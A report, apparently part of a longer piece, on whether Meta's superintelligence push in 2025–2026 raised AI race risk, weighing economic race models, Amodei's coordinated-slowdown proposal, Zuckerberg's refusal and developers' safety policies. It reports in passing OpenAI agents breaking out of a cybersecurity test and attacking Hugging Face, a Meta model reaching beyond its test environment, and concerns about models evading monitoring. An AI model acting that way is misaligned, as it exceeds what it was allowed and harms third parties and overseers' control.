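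Information also makes the race more dangerous. The table keeps µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with four teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 60% |
| Only its own | 60% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 61% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger, with one exception. An extra team can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, a fifth team lowers the risk from 0.60% to 0.52%. The risk in that example was already very low, so the exception offers little reassurance about more dangerous races.

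### Dividing the same resources or adding more

Adding a competitor can raise the risk even if total resources stay the same, according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and spreading the same total over more companies shifts some of it from safety to speed. If Meta's recruits would otherwise have done the same work elsewhere, the waiting-time formula would show no change, but in this model the race would still become faster and more dangerous.

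They also find that above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Giving each company more money always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, the money also lets companies afford more safety, but above the critical number it makes the outcome more dangerous. Meta's wealth could therefore make the outcome safer or more dangerous, and nobody knows what the critical number is for real AI companies.

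The model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, better fits a newcomer that brings its own computing capacity. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing capacity to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster brings its rewards sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but also increases a danger that all laboratories share.

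A laboratory slows down by another month only if doing so reduces the total danger by more than a certain hurdle. For N laboratories the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and, for three laboratories, π at one half. The hurdle is then 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If the three laboratories agreed on a common speed, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month, because none could take the prize from another by going faster.

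| Racing laboratories | Hurdle per month | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | Higher still | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The levels of risk in the table are assumptions more than findings. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would reproduce them. The table is more useful for showing how risk changes as laboratories are added. A third laboratory adds 22 percentage points and a fourth adds six. A fifth adds nothing, because the other four already use all their chips for capability research except the 5% that the model reserves for safety.

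That pattern depends on how Gan counts danger. In the table, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may race slightly less hard once there are more than three. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, because there is one more dangerous project.

### Leaders and followers

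Gan, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, assumes that an extra competitor is similar to the existing ones. But Meta was well behind the leaders in 2025, and a competitor that is behind can have a very different effect on race pressure.

In some races, another well-funded developer adds no pressure. Gilbert, in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, surveys models in which a company succeeds once it has done a known amount of research. A company with a big enough lead cannot lose such a race, so a newcomer that starts far behind should not change the pace of the race. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that only has to stop the others from overtaking and does not need more sail.

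Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, a follower matters only if it comes closer to the leader than anyone else has. The winner's safety level equals its lead over the second-best team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e = 1, the leader's capability is 1.6 and the runner-up's is 1.2. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. A newcomer with a capability of 0.9 changes nothing, but one with 1.5 cuts the leader's safety level to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90%.

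AI research is less predictable than a race over a fixed distance. Gilbert notes that when discovery depends partly on luck, a company that is behind can catch up or overtake the leader, although the leader usually remains more likely to win. He describes simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which a follower may invest more than the leader, which can rely on what it already knows. In some models, a company with less research experience can be the favourite because it values the prize more, is more patient or can add research more cheaply. Zuckerberg was betting on something like this when he started the push.

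*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a leader and a follower that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, so a follower that is still catching up adds no danger of its own, though it does reduce the leader's profits.

They find two patterns of behaviour. In one, both companies race forever. In the other, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader may pause for it, but only if safety is not already too far behind. Both then move no faster than safety research allows. Which pattern can last depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, where safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, waiting for the follower cannot last if the rate of disaster in a race is below 0.5 per unit of time, and permanent racing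 cannot last if it is above 1.0. Between those rates, either pattern is possible, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect.

In that middle range, the leader can wait if it expects the follower to slow down too after catching up. It is under more pressure if it expects the follower to keep racing, because waiting would then only give up its lead. That expectation is more reasonable when the follower is well funded and its chief executive has publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown, as Zuckerberg did in 2026.

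Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models for longer, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The two papers differ in what companies can do with information about their rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only encourages them to cut it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can watch each other and retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation keeps them slow. Real developers keep making decisions for years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption.

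The company that is behind may be the most tempted to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and players who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The experiment is only suggestive, because a large company has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider. Meta's decision to delay its Muse assistant for safety reasons is slight evidence against applying the result too directly to companies.

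*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may hold back to learn from a rival's experience with a new system, but that they are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. Recruiting from rivals spreads the same methods between companies, so Meta's hiring could have increased the pressure to release early even if it added no new research.

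### The argument that Meta raised the pressure

People who think Meta raised race pressure usually point first to its money. Most companies that fall behind at the frontier eventually run out of funds, but Meta could pay for several failed attempts from its advertising profits. In July 2025, the opinion column *Zuckerberg’s $100 Million AI Job Offers Are Paying Off* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) argued that Zuckerberg was "coming from behind with a viable shot at getting there first". A year later, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis called Meta's expansion of computing capacity the most aggressive they had ever seen.

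Historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the contest between a handful of companies as barely controlled, with only financial and physical limits. This gives a reason to think that money matters more in this race than in most, since a company that can spend more than its rivals can directly ease the financial limit.

Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. Investors can sell their shares but cannot replace him or force him to abandon a project. Rivals therefore had little reason to hope that one bad year would make Meta give up. In terms of the models Gilbert surveys, Meta could act like a company that was more patient, or valued winning more, than its position in 2025 would suggest.

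The third part of the argument is that Meta, which already had billions of users, made superintelligence a respectable investment for other companies by declaring it a goal. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, told Brodsky for *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* that mainstream technology leaders were now "normalizing" an idea once dismissed as speculative. Yampolskiy also thought that the large platforms were already accelerating progress.

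Meta's description of the goal may also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call hostility. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* rejects the idea that a few experts who control superintelligence should decide what is best for humanity, and argues that people should decide for themselves. A developer that sees its rivals' vision as undemocratic has more reason to mind losing to them. However, OpenAI and Anthropic already disagreed sharply, so Meta probably added little hostility between those two.

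The usual reply is that none of the three features was unique to Meta. Google had comparable wealth, and its founders also held a majority of the votes at its parent company. Elon Musk controlled xAI. The leaders of rival laboratories also already believed superintelligence was possible. Brodsky notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were pursuing similar projects, and Ilya Sutskever had named his company Safe Superintelligence a year before Meta's push.

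That reply works better against the third feature than the first two. Adding a wealthy and patient competitor can increase pressure even if the race already has one, just as adding a fifth team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The effect depends on whether the new competitor can turn its money into competitive models.

### The argument that Meta changed little

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought in July 2025 that Meta could not yet raise race pressure. In ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks Meta's multi-billion dollar hiring spree*, he says that Meta was "not at the frontier" and that its hiring was probably rational because it was behind and had to do something. Hassabis was losing staff to Meta at the time, which gave him a reason to belittle it, but his description was accurate. On his account, the push was more a response to race pressure than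 a source of it.

Goldman had taken a similar view in June, calling the new laboratory a "bid for relevance" in Meta's competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August, Fortune described the push as an extension of Meta's product business and quoted a prediction that the new team would need a "period of acclimation" before it could produce competitive models. If Meta mainly wanted better features for Instagram and WhatsApp, it was less of a threat to a company selling coding tools to businesses.

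The leaders were also under pressure from each other. Kan and colleagues, who were impressed by Meta's computing capacity, wrote in the same article that frontier AI increasingly felt like a "two horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had already declared its "code red" in response to Google's release of Gemini 3. If each leader was already going as fast as it could to stay ahead of the other two, a fourth competitor could not make it go much faster. Gan's fifth laboratory has no effect for the same reason.

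China is another source of pressure, unrelated to Meta. Ferguson sees the rivalry between the United States and China as a second race alongside the one between companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI with two equal players, on the grounds that this fits the contest between the two countries, though it acknowledges that there may be more participants. In a race of that kind, adding a fourth or fifth American developer matters only if it makes one of the two countries faster.

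Those who believe that Meta mattered can answer that followers sometimes catch up. The models in which a distant follower has no effect mostly depend on the leader knowing that it cannot lose, and no AI developer could be sure of that. DeepSeek had surprised the American companies in January 2025 with far less money than Meta had. OpenAI's leaders could reasonably have taken precautions against Meta in 2025 even if they thought Meta would probably fail, especially since it was hiring the people who had built their best models.

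Meta could add to race pressure even though strong rivals already existed, because pressure can come from several companies at once. Those rivals do limit how much Meta could add. By June 2026, Hassabis was describing the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worrying about a race to the bottom among the top laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Meta was by then one of several companies close behind the leaders, so his concern is not evidence that Meta in particular was to blame.

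### Meta's position in 2025 and in late 2026

Each model predicts more pressure only if certain things are true of Meta, and several of those things changed between the start of the push and the end of 2026.

| Model | What has to be true of Meta | In 2025 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-time formula | Its effort adds to the total | Doubtful for researchers, more plausible for computing | More plausible, with a working team and more computing capacity |
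| Loury; Lee and Wilde | It has a real chance of finishing first | Small | Larger, but still below the leaders' |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | It is the leader's closest rival | No | At most briefly |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | It adds a competitor for fixed resources | Partly, since researchers were scarce but Meta was already competing | The same, unless it would otherwise have dropped out |
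| Gan | It is roughly equal to the other laboratories | Equal in computing but not in research | Nearly |
| Fudenberg and Koh | It is a follower that can catch up | Uncertain | Yes |

The change in the last column comes mostly from Meta's models, which had almost caught up with the leaders' by October 2026. Meta was already rich and controlled by Zuckerberg when its Llama models fell behind, so its money and his control cannot have been enough by themselves to put much pressure on rivals.

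According to the models, the leaders had little reason in 2025 to cut safety work because of anything Meta might soon release. They had more reason to worry about losing staff. By late 2026, a leader that slowed down for three months could expect Meta to catch up or pass it, which was not true when Zuckerberg founded MSL.

The same leader could expect at least one of its other rivals to pass it too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already racing, so Meta is at best the fourth laboratory in Gan's table. In that table, the fourth laboratory adds six percentage points to the risk, while the third adds 22. Meta may not be the fourth, because SpaceXAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI were also close to the frontier by July 2026. Meta's progress would matter more if one of the three leaders fell behind, or if the three tried to slow down together and needed every strong competitor to join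 them.

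## Meta and the proposals for a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading developers to slow down together. Zuckerberg declined within days.

Pressure for a slowdown had been growing since July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman paused OpenAI's model training and said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories, along with Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist,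 Jakub Pachocki.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that behaved just as badly but was more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

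Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so, but he did not ask them to stop training models. His plan had three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors with access like an employee's check a company's safety practices and training | Each company alone | Anthropic has started |
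| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Talks on standards, but no agreed limit |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | Governments | A US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the behavior of dangerous ones.

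Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. But none of them had to give up anything to agree with an essay. Critics also questioned Amodei's own interest in the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

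A coordinated slowdown also risked violating American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including some agreements between competitors to limit output. Lawfare warns that a detailed pause agreed by rival developers could look like one of these. On 18 September, four consumers filed a complaint in San Francisco alleging that the pacing effort was an agreement to restrain product improvement. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that the complaint targets four of Meta's rivals but not Meta or Microsoft, neither of which had publicly accepted the proposal.

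### Zuckerberg's arguments

Zuckerberg responded on X on 15 September without naming Anthropic. He argued that developers already have good reasons to be careful, starting with their customers. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

This argument works well for faults that customers notice. A person whose assistant books the wrong flight will probably try a different assistant. The argument works less well when the harm falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, or when a model hides what it has done. A customer might even prefer an agent that breaks a rule to finish the job.

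His second reason was that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). In August, Meta itself agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers. That is a large sum even for Meta, but the settlement came long after it had built the platforms.

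Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer expects to gain $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is bad for society. But if the developer could pay at most $1 trillion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $10 billion, and it still expects to gain by releasing. Amodei later said that liability is not enough and asked for regulation as well, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

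Zuckerberg's third argument was that each developer can slow down alone. Meta had delayed its Muse assistant for several months to make it safer, and he wrote that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". OpenAI's decisions also support this argument, since it paused training in July and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without waiting for an agreement.

The Muse delay differed from the slowdown Amodei wanted because Meta held back a product while it kept releasing better versions of the underlying models. Holding back a product protects its users from known faults but does not give safety researchers more time before the next, more capable model arrives. A company that stops training to give them that time may fall behind its competitors.

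Finally, Zuckerberg wanted developers to commit "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, and he said Meta was doing this. He and Amodei partly agree here, since both consider a race to self-improving AI dangerous. However, a majority can still leave a lot for research. Meta has not given its exact split, but if it spent three-quarters of its planned $145 billion in 2026 capital expenditure on serving people, about $36 billion would remain. That is about five times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025, although the two kinds of spending are only roughly comparable.

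In a later interview, Zuckerberg again told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" and complained of rhetoric "filled with doom". He thought developers should focus on making AI understand what its users want and handle that information discreetly. Forlini reported that he rejected a coordinated slowdown again in October, in an interview with the *Financial Times* after Meta released Muse Wonder.

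He did agree to some coordination. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal duties and did not limit the pace of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

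### From a general plan to measurable limits

Support for a slowdown became more specific after Zuckerberg refused. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to pace frontier development and prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would bind Meta even without Zuckerberg's agreement.

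The same month, Pachocki suggested a way to measure progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each correct next word or piece of a word. Perplexity is then

perplexity = e^loss

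A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Each developer would promise not to go below a shared perplexity limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November. They wanted evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with proof of sufficient safeguards required before developers pass each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) covered this as a proposal for developers to agree on. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal leaves the most important numbers open. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the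 future*, Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is close to Zuckerberg's wish for a "balance of power".

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

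The second problem is that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

A limit on perplexity could still slow progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models of equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading private models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining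 would work harder on everything else.

Meta might gain from a fixed ceiling on AI capabilities, because it would stop the leader first and let companies behind it catch up. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would instead keep Meta in its current place.

### When one refusal undoes an agreement

After Muse Wonder came out, Forlini argued that Meta had ended any hope of pacing frontier AI development. She called this a weakest-link problem, in which an agreement is only as effective as the least cooperative company allows.

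Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to develop AI at half speed, and Meta, which is 2.5 months behind, refuses. Each month Meta makes a month's progress and the others half a month's, so Meta catches up after five months. By then the others have made only 2.5 months' progress, which puts the frontier 2.5 months behind where it would have been. If Meta can keep up its speed once it leads, the agreement delays the frontier no further. The other three must then speed up or let Meta pass them, and if they expect this from the start, they may never slow down.

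If the companies in the agreement move at a fraction s of their old speed, then

time until the outsider draws level = lead ÷ (1 − s)

delay gained = lead

The delay does not depend on how sharply the developers ahead of Meta slow down. If they stop completely, Meta catches up in 2.5 months instead of five, and the frontier is still delayed by 2.5 months.

| Lead over the closest outsider | Outsider draws level if the others go at half speed | Outsider draws level if the others stop | Delay gained |
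|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 5 months | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 24 months | 24 months |

Amodei hoped a slowdown would provide an extra year or two. An agreement without Meta could have done that if Meta had still been a year or more behind, but by October 2026 Meta was probably less than ten weeks behind. The superintelligence push made a slowdown harder most clearly by closing this gap. If Llama had continued to fall behind under its old management, Zuckerberg's refusal would have mattered much less.

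The calculation probably overstates how easily an outsider can take the lead. A company catching up can copy methods others have already proved, but it loses that advantage once it is in front. Meta's progress also depended partly on people who had learned their methods at OpenAI and Google. If Meta slowed down after catching up, the agreement would gain more time than its members' original lead.

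A partial agreement can also reduce risk without delaying anything, if each developer adds its own risk. Suppose each of four developers independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and a 1% chance if it is careful.

| What the four developers do | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All hurry | 18.5% |
| Three are careful and one hurries | 7.8% |
| All are careful | 3.9% |

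An agreement among three of the four developers achieves almost three-quarters of what an agreement among all four would. But it achieves little if the main danger comes from whoever first builds a particular kind of system, because the developer that doesn't slow down will probably build it first. Some measures, such as embedded evaluators, work even if some developers don't take part, since an inspector at Anthropic can find a fault there whatever Meta does.

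Axios described the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which differs from a weakest-link problem. In a weakest-link problem, every company would rather slow down if all the others do, so Meta's agreement could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. If Axios is right, every company would have had a reason to cheat even if Zuckerberg had signed, so the agreement would have needed inspections and penalties.

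### Whether Meta ended the prospect of a slowdown

The discussion continued after Zuckerberg's refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed proposals in the ten weeks before 5 December, after both his post and Muse Wonder. But no developer had accepted a binding limit on its speed, and Meta was only one of several reasons.

Anthropic's own position was one obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. In Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies do not, but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does. Zuckerberg's refusal cannot explain that condition, because Amodei's essay had set it before Zuckerberg responded. Anthropic's warning to investors that it had to "close the loop" or lose to rivals would also have applied if Meta had never recovered from Llama 4.

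The proposals also lacked government support. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without it, and the antitrust complaint showed that the legal risk was real. Zuckerberg's signature would not have made a joint limit legal. Trump preferred companies to police themselves and promised not to "stifle" the technology.

Nvidia also opposed a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a Salesforce conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post that a company should pause if its product is unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would slow down, so it had a financial interest in the outcome. It could also supply any developer that stayed outside an agreement, although it could not overtake the leaders the way Meta could. Huang sat beside Trump when the companies signed the accord.

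Google's position was less clear. Hassabis supported Amodei, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the accord, but neither act committed the company to a slower schedule. If Google had refused to slow down, Meta's agreement would have had little effect.

Chinese developers are the best reason to doubt that Meta's refusal was decisive. The delay gained from a slowdown depends on how far behind the closest company outside the agreement is, and in July that company was not Meta, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Meta's newest model. Meta has since improved a great deal. If it is now 2.5 months behind the leaders and the best Chinese developer is four months behind, Zuckerberg's refusal would shorten the possible delay by six weeks, from four months to 2.5. The loss would be much larger if export controls on chips slowed Chinese developers, or if the United States and China,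 which so far have only a hotline for reporting incidents, reached an agreement of their own.

Meta is therefore one of several obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and probably not the largest. Its refusal would be decisive if the government permitted a joint limit, Google and SpaceXAI accepted it, and Chinese developers were either bound by it or far behind.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

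Developers had planned for uncooperative rivals before the proposals for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

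No developer is known to have used one of these clauses because of Meta. The closest example is from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Its leaders argued that stopping alone made little sense while competitors kept going. But Anthropic changed the policy instead of invoking the exception, and it is unlikely to have had Meta in mind, because Muse Spark was still about six weeks away. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month that Muse reached the top of the app chart, which is the opposite of relaxing safeguards in response to Meta.

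Meta's first policy of this kind, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk Meta could not reduce. Unlike its main rivals' policies, the framework did not cover AI that automates AI research, the development that most worries Amodei. Meta added loss of control in an updated framework, which it used for Muse Spark in 2026. The original version also judged a model by the harm that only that model would make possible. Under that test, a rival's dangerous release can make Meta's next model count as less of a risk. OpenAI's clause has a similar effect, but Meta's test involves no public announcement.

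The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated Meta below the three leading developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and both Meta and xAI a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The grades predate the Muse models, so they describe Meta's record when it was still behind the leaders.

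Meta's conduct in 2026 was mixed. It delayed Muse, signed the accord and, like OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed a test in which a model had reached beyond its intended environment. It also hired the founders of the safety start-up Virtue AI and let them go a few months later. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to give the US government early versions of their models for testing. Meta was not part of that deal. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that Meta attended the August White House meeting that produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg spoke at the signing of the accord about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord's outside auditors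 could help build that confidence if Meta lets them publish their findings.
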